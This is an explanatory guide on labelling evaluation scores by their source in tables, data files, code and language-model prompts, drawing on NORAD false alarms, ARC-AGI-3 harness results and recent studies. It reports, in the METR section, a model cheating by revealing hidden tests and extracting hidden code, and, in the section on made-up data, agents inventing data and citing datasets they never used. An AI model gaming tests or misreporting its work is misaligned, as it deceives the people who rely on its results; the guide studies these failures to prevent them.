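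Another slide from the same Boeing (2003) briefing shows how much depended on that last line. It lists Crater's predictions to one decimal place, and the first row predicts damage 4.7 deep in a tile no more than 2.8 thick. At face value, this meant the foam would have gone right through the tile. The slide then lists reasons to discount the prediction, including that Crater had reported damage in tests where there was none. Those tests used far smaller pieces of foam, so they were poor grounds for expecting Crater to overestimate the damage this time.

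The slide's wording was also ambiguous. Tufte counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings that ranged from a barely relevant test result to a 640-fold difference. The line above the two volumes described the flight as "significantly outside of test database", which a reader who skipped the volumes could have taken to mean a small extrapolation.

The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes even after staff had cut it heavily. By the time it reached the managers in charge of the mission, it was a three-minute topic. A caveat in the last line of a slide is unlikely to remain after so much cutting.

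The slide was only one of many failures. The board also found that managers had refused requests for pictures of the damage, that engineers working without their usual supervision had run Crater, and that safety staff had largely kept quiet. Tufte analysed the slide after the accident, when everyone knew which line mattered. Nobody can tell whether a better title would have changed the decision, though writing one would have taken no extra effort.

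The support team could title its slide "Human reviewers put the agent below the launch threshold", so that a director who reads only the title learns the most important result. "Agent passes three of four tests" is also true, but it leaves the only result from human reviewers in the small print.

### Column heading, cell or footnote

The slide shows that a limitation that changes the conclusion should go at the top. In a table, a label can go in the column heading, the cell or a footnote. In September 2026, two organisations published the same test results with labels in different places.

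ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to the games and control what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

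The Standard and Provider Adapter scores are both direct measurements, and neither is the ground truth. According to ARC Prize, the Standard score compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter score shows how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it. ARC Prize gave each harness its own column and explained it in the heading, so that anyone reading a score from the table would also see the explanation.

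The ARC-AGI-3 row of the table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI mentions in a footnote that it ran Astra with its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The footnote leaves out both the 62.7% and the fact that the other models' scores came from a different harness. The page's opening paragraphs repeat the 99.9% without mentioning the harness.

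TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely, and admits that TNW itself published it without the footnoted caveat. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. TNW also notes that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so part of the gap between the companies' models comes from the harnesses.

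Readers who started from the other table could get it right. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported both results on launch day and distinguished them in the headline. Comparing one careful reporter with one careless one doesn't prove that column headings work better than footnotes, since the two may have differed in many other ways. Journalists also had a reason to prefer the more dramatic number.

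Footnote marks can also corrupt nearby numbers when software extracts a table as plain text. In OpenAI's table, the small "1" after the 99.9% can run into the next figure, so the reader loses the label and sees Sol's 7.8% as 17.8%.

OpenAI argued for its own harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), writing that Sol's low official scores had puzzled it, given what the model could do elsewhere. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. If customers use the model with those settings, the higher score may well be the better guide to the performance they will get. That is a reason to publish the score with the name of the harness beside it.

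Even ARC Prize's two columns would be clearer with the short label "best of six settings". The foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and each headline figure is the highest of the six scores. This hardly matters with the Provider Adapter harness, where the scores range only from 96.7% to 99.9%. With the Standard harness they range from 17.5% to 62.7%, so someone who runs the model at a lower setting could get a far worse result than the headline figure.

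Details that don't change how anyone reads the number, such as the exact date of a run, still belong in footnotes. But if a reader who skips the footnotes would draw a wrong conclusion, the missing information has to move into the heading or the cell.

### When one test gives three answers

Separate columns work well for two clearly different conditions. Labelling is harder when the result depends on a decision most readers don't know anyone had to make.

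This happened to METR when it tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. The model often cheated. In some tasks it sent in work containing code that revealed the hidden tests, and in one it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how to score those attempts, and METR (2026) published the result for each rule:

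| How METR scored the cheating | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond what its tasks can reliably measure |

The same test runs give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. A table with a single "Time horizon" column could show only one of them, and a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would have no reason to suspect that there were others. METR didn't offer any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

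The range of the three numbers is informative even to someone who needs a single number, because it shows that the test no longer works well for a model that cheats this often. If METR had to put one number in a chart, the obvious choice would be the one from its standard method, which allows a comparison with earlier models. That number would then need a label something like "cheating counted as failure", because "11.3 hours" means little without it.

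METR also disclosed a different limitation well. At the top of its post, above the summary, it said that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the text. It put the explanation in a footnote, including that it had not changed any conclusions as a result. This way, even a reader in a hurry learns the fact that affects how far to trust the post.

### The support team's table, before and after

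The support team's original table looked like this:

| Metric | Result |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 91% |
| Success rate | 84% |
| Success rate | 80% |
| Success rate | 71% |

Every number in it is correct, yet a director would probably conclude that the agent succeeds about four times out of five and that one test came out a bit low. The new version contains the same four numbers, plus the corrected estimate from the validation sample:

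| What the team counted | Result | Who or what judged it | Comparison with human reviewers | Use it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot conversations in which the agent solved the problem | **71%, measured** (65% to 77%) | Human reviewers, who read a random sample of 200 | This is the reference, but reviewers could not see whether refunds arrived | The launch decision |
| The same, for all 5,000 pilot conversations | **70%, estimated** (65% to 75%) | A judge model, with its average error subtracted | The correction uses the reviewers' 200 verdicts | The launch decision |
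| The same, without the correction | **80%, judged by a model** | A judge model, which graded all 5,000 | 10 points too high on the same 200 conversations | Nothing on its own |
| Test conversations that simulated users marked as solved | **84%, simulated** | Language models, which also played the customers | None yet | Finding crashes and rejecting clearly worse versions |
| Test conversations that left the correct records | **91%, proxy** | A script, after engineers typed the customers' lines | None yet | Finding mistakes in the records |

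The new table omits the words "success rate" because they made the four results look comparable. Each row now starts with what the team counted. The rows run from the strongest evidence for the launch decision to the weakest, whereas the old table happened to put the highest number first. Each value's class is in the same cell as the number, so someone who copies only that cell will probably copy the class too.

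The team also considered giving each class its own column, as ARC Prize did with its harnesses, but each row here has only one value, so the table would be mostly blank. Separate columns suit a table in which most rows have a value in every column, such as one comparing six versions of the agent by both human and model judgement. An empty cell in the human-judgement column would then show at a glance that no person has judged that version.

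The new table leaves out the 4.5 because it didn't come from any measurement. On the demo page, the programmer can replace it with "No ratings yet". If the layout needs a number, "Sample score" should appear directly beside it in the same size. In the business case, the team should replace the £420,000 saving with £355,000, which is based on the reviewers' 71%, and label the new figure as assuming 100,000 enquiries a year.

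Five columns are too many for a slide. If there is room for only one line, the team can write: "Human reviewers found that the agent solved 71% of pilot problems (range 65% to 77%). We need 80% to launch."

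## Marking signals in data files, code and docstrings

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, and screens there showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The president's airborne command post for nuclear war took off without him, as did ten fighters.

Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an explanation that the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, had written for President Carter. The staff couldn't tell at once from the display that the attack was simulated, so they rightly began the procedures for a real one. They and officers at other command posts caught the mistake by comparing the display with the sensors. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the early-warning satellites had detected no launches.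 Officers at command posts that received sensor data directly noticed the mismatch within a minute. Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to rule out an attack, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack when the data moved onto the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain. It calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. After four months of investigation, Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, wrote that his staff couldn't make the machine involved, the Message Generator Recorder, fail the same way again. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

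NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but hadn't got the money. After the false alarm, it built a test centre away from the live system. The centre cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO). Separation keeps most simulated data out of a live system, but when some gets through, the person at the screen needs a mark on the data itself. None of these accounts mentions one.

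### Filler that looks like a real value

Seven months later, placeholder data caused another false alarm at NORAD. Its computers constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's staff saw nothing wrong because they had no display of what their system was sending out.

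Three days later, the same thing happened while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. NORAD then changed the line checks to a format with no field for the number of missiles, so a wrong digit could no longer make a line check look like an attack.

Evaluation files often contain filler values. Suppose a program writes 0 for every conversation that nobody has graded yet. If the agent solved all five graded conversations and five more are ungraded, its average is 50%. An empty value with a reason, such as "not graded yet", is better, but some data tools skip empty values when averaging and would report 100%. The program should also report how many conversations the average covers.

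Simulated values are harder to spot than zeros because they are designed to be realistic. *False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) describes tests at a new radar site that wasn't yet in operation. Two simulations went well, but in the next one the system classified a simulated target as real. A program that has to infer from a record's content whether it is simulated will sometimes be wrong. The program that generates the record can avoid this by labelling it as simulated when it is created.

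### Four standards that mark each record

Engineers and statisticians have built such marks into several widely used standards. They differ in what a receiver does when the mark is missing.

| Standard | What the records contain | Mark | If the mark is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) | Public warnings, for example of floods | Status: Actual, Exercise, System, Test or Draft | The message is invalid |
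| NMEA 0183 | Positions from satellite navigation receivers, especially on ships | Mode letter, with S for simulator | The message looks like one from older equipment |
| IEC 61850 | Messages between devices that protect electrical substations | Simulation flag, true or false | The message counts as real |
| SDMX | Official statistics | Status code, such as E for estimated or F for forecast | The value counts as normal |

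CAP has the strictest rule. Every alert must have a status, and "Actual" is one of the five options, so a sender has to claim that an emergency is real. Of the other four, "Exercise" marks alerts that only exercise participants should act on, and "Test" marks alerts that everyone should disregard. "System" marks the alert network's internal messages, which would include line checks like NORAD's, and "Draft" marks templates that nobody should act on yet. However, the rule only ensures that the sender chose a status, so a sender who picks "Actual" during a drill will still alarm people.

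The mode letter was added to NMEA 0183 when the format was already in use. Older chart displays couldn't interpret the letter and would have ignored the S that marks a simulated position. But they did read an existing field that marks a position as valid or not valid, and the standard requires manufacturers to set it to "not valid" whenever the mode is S. An old display therefore rejects a simulated position even though it can't interpret the S. This protection fails if a simulator uses the old format, without the letter, and marks its positions as valid.

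In IEC 61850, a receiving device normally ignores any message whose simulation flag is true. To test the device, an engineer changes a setting so that it accepts simulated messages in place of the real ones. The device treats any message without the flag as real, so test equipment that fails to set the flag could trip a circuit breaker.

That default is reasonable in a substation. If a device ignored a genuine fault message because a flag was missing, the fault could destroy equipment or injure someone, which is usually worse than an unnecessary power cut. The rules for alerting US bombers in June 1980 followed similar reasoning. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer was instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the warning systems.

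SDMX's default is riskier for readers. Its common code list has separate codes for estimated, imputed, provisional and forecast values, and a value with no code is assumed to be a "normal value". This saves work because most official figures are normal. But if someone exports a table without the status column, readers can't tell the forecasts from actual results.

An evaluation result should count as measured only if its record carries the mark "measured", and as unknown if it has no mark. The consequences of rejecting or accepting an unmarked value differ from those in a substation. If the support team's program does not average an unmarked score, somebody spends an hour finding out where the score came from, but if it treats the score as measured, the company may launch an agent that fails three customers in ten.

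Old files will cause the most trouble when the team introduces this rule, because none of their records have marks. A script can mark these records "unknown", and people can replace that mark as they trace each score. The team will be tempted to have the script write "measured" everywhere so that the program runs again, but that would restore the dangerous default and hide it, since nobody could then tell which scores a person had checked and which the script had marked.

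### Rewriting a function called accuracy()

Suppose the support team's program contains this function, a named piece of code that other parts of the program can use:

```python
def accuracy(conversations):
    """Return the agent's accuracy."""
    passed = [judge(c) for c in conversations]
    return sum(passed) / len(passed)
```

The text in triple quotes is the *docstring*, which describes the function for anyone who wants to use it without reading its code. The function returns 0.80 for the 5,000 pilot conversations.

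"Accuracy" normally means the share of answers that are correct, but the third line shows that the function uses a judge model's assessment. The docstring only repeats the function's name. The function returns a bare number, so once another part of the program stores it, nothing indicates that it came from a judge model. The function would also accept simulated conversations and return the same kind of number.

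Here is a version that fixes these problems:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass
from enum import Enum

class Source(Enum):
    MEASURED = "measured"
    PROXY = "proxy"
    MODEL_JUDGED = "judged by a model"
    SIMULATED = "simulated"
    ESTIMATED = "estimated"
    PLACEHOLDER = "placeholder"

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Score:
    value: float
    source: Source      # required, with no default
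    n: int              # number of conversations
    made_by: str

    def __post_init__(self):
        if not isinstance(self.source, Source):
            raise TypeError("every score needs a source")

def judge_pass_rate(conversations, judge) -> Score:
    """Return the share of real conversations that a judge model passed.

    This is not accuracy: the verdicts come from a model, not a person.
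    Stops with an error if any conversation is not marked as real.
    """
    for c in conversations:
        if c.customer != "real":
            raise ValueError(f"{c.id}: customer is {c.customer}")
    passed = sum(judge.passes(c) for c in conversations)
    return Score(
        value=passed / len(conversations),
        source=Source.MODEL_JUDGED,
        n=len(conversations),
        made_by=judge.version,
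    )
```

The new name describes what the function computes. McDermott's "G0034" would also have avoided the false claim, but a colleague would have to read the code to learn what the function does. The docstring begins with what the function counts and then rules out the most likely misreading.

The docstring leaves out how the judge compared with the reviewers because that result applies to only one version of the judge, and the team may forget to update the docstring when it replaces the judge. The result belongs in the saved record, beside the version it describes.

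The function returns a `Score` instead of a bare number. `Score` is a *type*, a kind of value with rules about what it must contain, and creating one without a source causes an error. The function also checks that every conversation is marked "real" and stops the program if one is simulated or unmarked.

Python has no rule for adding two `Score` values, so the usual ways of averaging a list of numbers fail. The team has to write its own function, which can compare the sources first:

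```python
def mean_score(scores) -> Score:
    """Return the mean of scores that all have the same source."""
    sources = {s.source for s in scores}
    if len(sources) != 1:
        raise ValueError(f"different sources: {sources}")
    return Score(
        value=sum(s.value for s in scores) / len(scores),
        source=sources.pop(),
        n=sum(s.n for s in scores),
        made_by="mean of " + ", ".join(s.made_by for s in scores),
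    )
```

If an analyst tries to average the simulated users' 84% with the reviewers' 71%, the program stops and lists both sources. She can still extract the bare numbers and average them, but she has to do it on purpose, and a colleague reviewing the code can see it. If the team sometimes needs a mixed average, it can write a second function, `mean_of_mixed_sources`, that returns the list of sources along with the result.

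The check does not distinguish between scores that are both "judged by a model" but come from different judges or groups of customers, so `mean_score` would average them without raising an error. A team that compares several products should make the check cover the judge and the customer group too.

When the program saves the judge model's score, it adds a description of what the team counted and the two parts of the label that depend on the check:

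```json
{
  "counted": "pilot conversations the agent solved",
  "value": 0.80,
  "source": "judged by a model",
  "n": 5000,
  "made_by": "judge model, version 3",
  "check": "same 200 conversations: judge 0.81, reviewers 0.71",
  "use_for": "nothing on its own"
}
```

In a spreadsheet or CSV file, the source should have its own column, filled in for every row. A note at the top of the file, or a folder called "simulated", works only until someone copies rows into another file.

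This is a lot of code for one percentage. In a script that one person will run once and delete, a good name is probably enough. The type becomes worthwhile when other programs, or people who haven't read the function, use the scores.

### What wrong names and comments do to readers

Two small bodies of evidence suggest that a misleading description in code can be worse than none.

In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Eran Avidan and Dror Feitelson asked nine professional developers to work out what six pieces of real code did. The developers saw either the original variable names or single letters. For three of the six pieces, the researchers found no significant difference, which they attributed to poor or even misleading names. With only nine developers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it gives McDermott's advice some support, since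 a meaningless name sometimes served readers about as well as the programmer's own.

*Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding* (Macke and Doyle, 2024) found that incorrect documentation made language models much worse at understanding code, while missing or incomplete documentation made no significant difference. Newer models may be better at noticing when a comment contradicts the code, but a model often sees only the name and docstring of a function it is going to use, so it cannot check them against the code.

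Neither experiment used evaluation code or measured trust in a result, but they suggest that a programmer who changes what a function does and has no time to rewrite the docstring should delete it. An outdated docstring that reads "Return the agent's accuracy" does more harm than a missing one, because a reader who finds no docstring has a reason to look at the code.

### When the program makes up missing data

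A program can also create an unmarked placeholder by itself. Suppose the support team's dashboard reads the reviewers' result from a file, and a programmer wants the page to keep working if the file is missing:

```python
try:
    score = load_reviewer_score()
except FileNotFoundError:
    score = 0.70   # temporary
```

In a *silent fallback*, a program replaces a missing value with another one without warning. Suppose a dashboard reads the percentage of customers' problems solved by an agent from a file, and shows 70% if the file is missing. Months later someone moves the file, and the dashboard shows 70% instead of 71%. Nobody notices, because 70% is plausible. If the next version of the agent solves only half of the problems, the dashboard will still show 70%.

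AI agents that write and run their own code can substitute made-up data for real data without a programmer having planned it. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe 28 incidents from four AI systems that their group built to find and analyse climate and other Earth-science data. When a download failed, some agents put random numbers in variables named as if they held climate model output. Early versions also made up climate averages, reported them with high confidence and cited real datasets that they hadn't used.

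In other incidents, systems presented a failure as a finding without inventing any data. A software update broke one system's literature search, and the system reported "no relevant documents found" instead of an error. The developers later found 28 identical errors in the logs. Another system looked up natural hazards for a coastal city prone to storm surges and got an empty table because the source had a gap in coverage. It reported that the city had no recorded disasters, which a resident could take to mean that the city was safe.

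These incidents show that such failures happen in working systems, but Kuznetsov and colleagues chose them to illustrate what can go wrong, and they warn against calculating rates from them. The incidents come from the researchers' own systems, so they knew where to look but may have missed failures that left no trace in the logs.

They responded by banning made-up substitutes. A tool that can't reach its real source must return an explicit failure that names what is missing. Before the agents' code runs, a separate program checks it for random numbers used in place of data. They also made "unknown" an acceptable answer, because an agent that must return a number can't answer honestly when there isn't one. A dashboard with room only for a percentage has the same problem.

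The support team can remove its fallback and let the page show "Reviewers' result not available". If the team needs to test the page with a number, the program can create a `Score` whose source is `PLACEHOLDER`. Invented data are also normal in automated tests. As at NORAD, it helps to keep such data where the live program can't read them.

A fallback to real data can mislead people too. In one incident, a team had picked ten climate models, three of them because they were detailed enough to capture the region's mountains. A later session replaced those three with coarser versions when it fetched the data, but still presented the result as "the ten selected models". Similarly, if the support team's judge model is unavailable, a program might switch to an older version. The score would still be correctly marked "judged by a model", but the comparison with the reviewers would no longer apply.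 The record should therefore name the version that graded the conversations, which may differ from the one the program requested.

Partial deliveries also need marking. One system requested climate data up to a future date, received only the years that existed, and reported full coverage with high confidence. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose that every delivery include a list of what the program requested, received and dropped. For the pilot, the list might read "5,000 requested, 4,310 graded, 690 timed out". If the longest and hardest conversations time out most often, the pass rate for the 4,310 graded conversations will overstate the rate for all 5,000.

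### Data that state what they may be compared with

The FAIR principles for sharing scientific data require it to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that data can meet all four requirements and still mislead an AI agent, because the principles rely on users being experts who know what the data are good for. They propose five further requirements, called AWARE (actionable, well-described, auditable, recipe-equipped and epistemically labelled).

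An *epistemically labelled* dataset states what kind of data it contains, such as direct observations or the output of a climate model, and what people may validly compare it with. These kinds of data look identical once a program has loaded them. Another kind, a *reanalysis*, combines observations with a model to reconstruct past weather, so it is neither a pure measurement nor a pure simulation.

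One incident shows why the second half of the label matters. A program calculated future climate change by subtracting a reanalysis of the past from a climate model's projection. The model differed systematically from the reanalysis even for the past, so the result included the model's own error. That error produced false warming and most of an apparent drying in one region. Both datasets were sound and correctly formatted, but the program should have subtracted the same model's simulation of the past.

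The support team could make this mistake when it tests a new version of the agent. Suppose the judge model passes 80% of the new version's conversations, and the only figure on file for the old version is the reviewers' 71%. The apparent improvement of 9 points is about what the judge's leniency alone would produce. A field reading "compare only with scores from the same judge model" would warn the analyst, and a program could enforce it with a check like the one `mean_score` uses to compare sources. Even then, the team would need to check that the judge is equally lenient towards both versions.

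AWARE is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether it reduces errors. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest testing it by giving the same agent the same tools and tasks, once with ordinary FAIR data and once with AWARE data, and comparing how often it gives wrong but plausible answers. They would also measure how often it rightly declines to answer, how often the safeguards raise false alarms and how much work the labels take. The labelling work may be the biggest obstacle. They cite a survey of 4,041 papers describing datasets, in which only 8% discussed the limits on generalising from the data, although the papers commonly documented collection methods.

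Labels alone may not be enough. In one incident, an agent found the file with the correct area of each grid cell but used a rough approximation instead. Kuznetsov and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an agent analysing river basins had the right information about its data but left out a necessary weighting. When the researchers restricted the models to validated tools, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82%. This was a single study with seven tasks, and the tools did much more than enforce labels. Still, it is a reason to put the most important rules into code that stops the program if they are broken, and not only into a description that an agent or a person may ignore.

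The support team can test its safeguards in an afternoon on a copy of the program by deleting the reviewers' file, removing the source from one score and adding a simulated conversation to the pilot data. If the dashboard still shows a percentage with no warning after any of these changes, a made-up or simulated number could reach the launch meeting.

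## Marking signals in prompts that language models read

A program can stop when a score has no source, but a language model will usually answer from whatever scores are in its prompt, the text that people or programs give it. Suppose the support team gives a language model its test results, along with comments from support staff, and asks whether the agent is ready to launch. If the prompt calls both the 84% and the 71% a "success rate", the model can't tell that the 84% comes from tests in which language models played the customers. Adding the word "simulated" to the 84% gives the model this information, but it helps only if the model then gives that score less weight.

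None of the experiments below tests the effect of that word on an evaluation score, and nobody seems to have published one that does. The closest studies, all from 2026, varied other things, such as a source's track record or how often a claim appeared. Their results differ so much between models that the team will have to test its own prompt.

### Recognising a label and acting on it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models that can identify the more reliable source also rely on it. In one scenario, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One observer's earlier reports had been right in 7 of 8 cases, the other's in 4 of 8. The researchers swapped only the two records and measured how much more often the model chose an answer when the observer with the better record gave it. In separate conversations, they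 asked the model which observer had the better record.

| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All six models could read the records, but Qwen3.8-27B made the same choices whichever observer had the better record. The table doesn't show which model judged best, because the scenarios had no single right answer and eight cases provide little evidence about any model. A low figure also doesn't mean that a model ignored evidence in general. For example, GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether the reports came from separate evidence or the same evidence.

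The support team therefore learns little by asking a model, "Which of these results is simulated?" A correct answer shows that the model can read the label, but the 84% may still influence its recommendation as much as before.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models rely more on the records by adding text just before the question. These are the results for the two larger models, again as the change in choice after the swap:

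| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| The relevant facts again, in prose | 25.6 points | 13.6 points |
| The same facts, organised by source | 25.2 points | 17.8 points |
| The organised facts and a rule for weighing them | 64.4 points | 65.0 points |

The rule instructed the model to consider each source's record, the quality of its evidence, whether several reports shared the same evidence, and when the events happened. It added 39.2 and 47.2 points without specifying which answer to choose. Organising the facts by source made little difference to how much these models relied on the records, so a team with limited time should write a rule before redesigning the layout.

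A rule won't work for every model. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect of the swap stayed below 1 point whatever the researchers added. They tested the rule only on these three models, so its effect on Qwen3.8-27B is unknown.

### Details that make a weak result look strong

A label often comes with other details, such as the size of the test and the range around the result. These details may raise a model's trust in the result more than the word "simulated" lowers it.

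In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as a company's customer retention. They varied how one source presented its estimate and measured how far each model's own estimate moved from the average of the other sources (scored as 0) towards that source's figure (scored as 1).

When the source disagreed with all the others, a bare number had little influence on the models. A plausible description of its method moved them most of the way towards its figure, and valid statistics moved them further. Statistics that could not be true produced about 74% of that further movement. One example was a 95% range 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, which would normally give a range of about 3.5 to 4 points.

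When asked to review the claim on its own, all six models identified the impossible range at least 95% of the time, and five usually identified an impossibly high correlation. The models seldom found a third flaw, which was in a significance test. In the chat, noticing a problem often had little effect on a model's estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a range of 48.97% to 49.03% as suspicious in its reasoning, but still estimated 52% to 55%, although the other sources averaged about 82%.

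Warnings didn't solve the problem. A general instruction to think critically had no meaningful effect. An instruction to check the statistics for consistency reduced the influence of impossible statistics in all six models, but it also reduced the influence of valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings produce blanket scepticism. That fits Sonnet 4.5, where the reductions were 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones, but it is too strong for Claude Opus 4.5, where they were 0.24 and only 0.05. A checklist of the exact errors to look for increased the influence of both kinds of statistics in two of the models.

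The study is only weak evidence against labels, because these models had to find the flaw themselves, while a label would state it. It is a stronger reason to be careful about the details given with a label. If the 84% comes from 1,000 simulated conversations, its sampling range is 82% to 86%, which looks more precise than the reviewers' 65% to 77%. The prompt should replace that range with the known difference between simulated and real customers, or state that nobody has measured it.

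### Vague sources and repeated claims

The wording that introduces a claim can also affect how much weight a model gives it. In Jhang (2026), *Hearsay or Fact?*, models read a short description of a scene and estimated how likely a statement about it was to be true. They then estimated again after reading one more sentence, which made the statement more or less likely. For instance, if people are carrying umbrellas on wet ground, it has probably rained, but rain is less likely if there is a water-splashing festival nearby.

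The extra sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the first wording, the estimates moved in the expected direction by an average of 16 to 29 points, depending on which of 15 set-ups was used (each a model run in a particular way). The second wording reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the reduction was 5.4 of 25.3 points, about a fifth.

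Part of that reduction came from estimates that moved the wrong way. Their share rose from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and six other set-ups showed a similar increase. Jhang's data also contain no standard for how far an estimate should move, so they can't show whether a fifth is too much or too little. "Someone said" doesn't indicate how often that person is right, and a prompt that describes the 84% as "reported by the test system" would be just as vague.

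Repetition can overcome a preference for better sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and organisations. Most models preferred tables from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media users. But when the researchers included a social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. The repetition shifted answer probabilities by an average of 30 percentage points. Telling the models not to let simple repetition influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference.

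The number of sources had much less effect than the number of copies. When the heading of a single table named two social media users, the average shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government.

Schuster and colleagues tested open-weight models from families such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, and newer models may behave differently. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, repeating a report made Claude Opus 4.7 choose the report's answer 17 points more often, made GPT-6 Sol choose it 23 points less often, and had a small effect on most of the other models. Neither change makes sense if the repeated report contains nothing new.

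The support team could easily create this problem by pasting the launch slide, the product plan and the board paper into one prompt, since all three contain the 84% figure. The team should list each result once, with the names of the documents that cite it next to the number.

### Scores that the model should not see

Some scores don't belong in the prompt at all. If a judge model is supposed to grade a revised answer on its merits, the previous version's score can only bias the grade.

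In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the prompt, they described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score below 4. They chose this score at random but presented it as genuine. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades with this information than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades fell by 0.71 on average, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B's grades fell by only 0.03.

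The design can't separate the number's effect from that of the other added details, and a genuine earlier score might be useful evidence. But the texts never changed, so the lower grades show that the judgements weren't independent. The researchers also tried a warning to disregard the added information. It didn't reduce the effect on the one model and task where they tested it with numerical grades, although a warning did improve accuracy in a separate test on company data.

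A model asked about the support agent is especially likely to depend on the numbers in its prompt, because it has no other knowledge of the agent. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that numbers in the prompt typically had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers to general-knowledge questions. When asked about invented quantities, the model returned the number in the prompt almost unchanged, which the study notes may be reasonable, since the model had nothing else to go on. If 84% is the only figure in the team's prompt, the model may give it as the answer even if it is well labelled.

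### Rewriting the prompt

If the launch depended only on whether the reviewers' figure reached 80%, the team could use an ordinary program, which would apply the same rule every time. It needs a language model only because it also wants the staff comments taken into account. For the numbers, the following wording is a cautious choice:

```text
Question: does the agent solve at least 80% of real customers' problems?

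Results:
71% | MEASURED | Human reviewers read 200 random pilot conversations.
     The range is 65% to 77%.
70% | ESTIMATED | A judge model passed 80% of 5,000 pilot conversations.
     We subtracted 10 points because it overestimated the pass rate by that much on the 200 that reviewers also read.
84% | SIMULATED | Language models played the customers and graded the results.
     We don't know how much the result differs from what real customers would produce.

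A language model reading these results should base its answer on measured results and on estimates corrected with them. It should use simulated results only to look for faults in the agent. The 71% and 70% figures share the same human verdicts, so the model should not count them as independent confirmation. If there is no measured result, it should answer "unknown".

Answer the question and name the result you relied on.
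```

Each value's class is on the same line as the number, and its known error is directly below. The team has already used a program to subtract the judge model's error, so the language model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. The rule comes just before the final instruction, close to where Zhang and colleagues put theirs. It refers to classes of result instead of particular numbers, so it will still apply when the next version of the agent has different scores.

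The team could also leave out the 84%, which would be safest for the launch question because the rule already bars the model from using simulated results to answer it. The figure is worth including only if the team also asks the model, in the same prompt, to look for faults.

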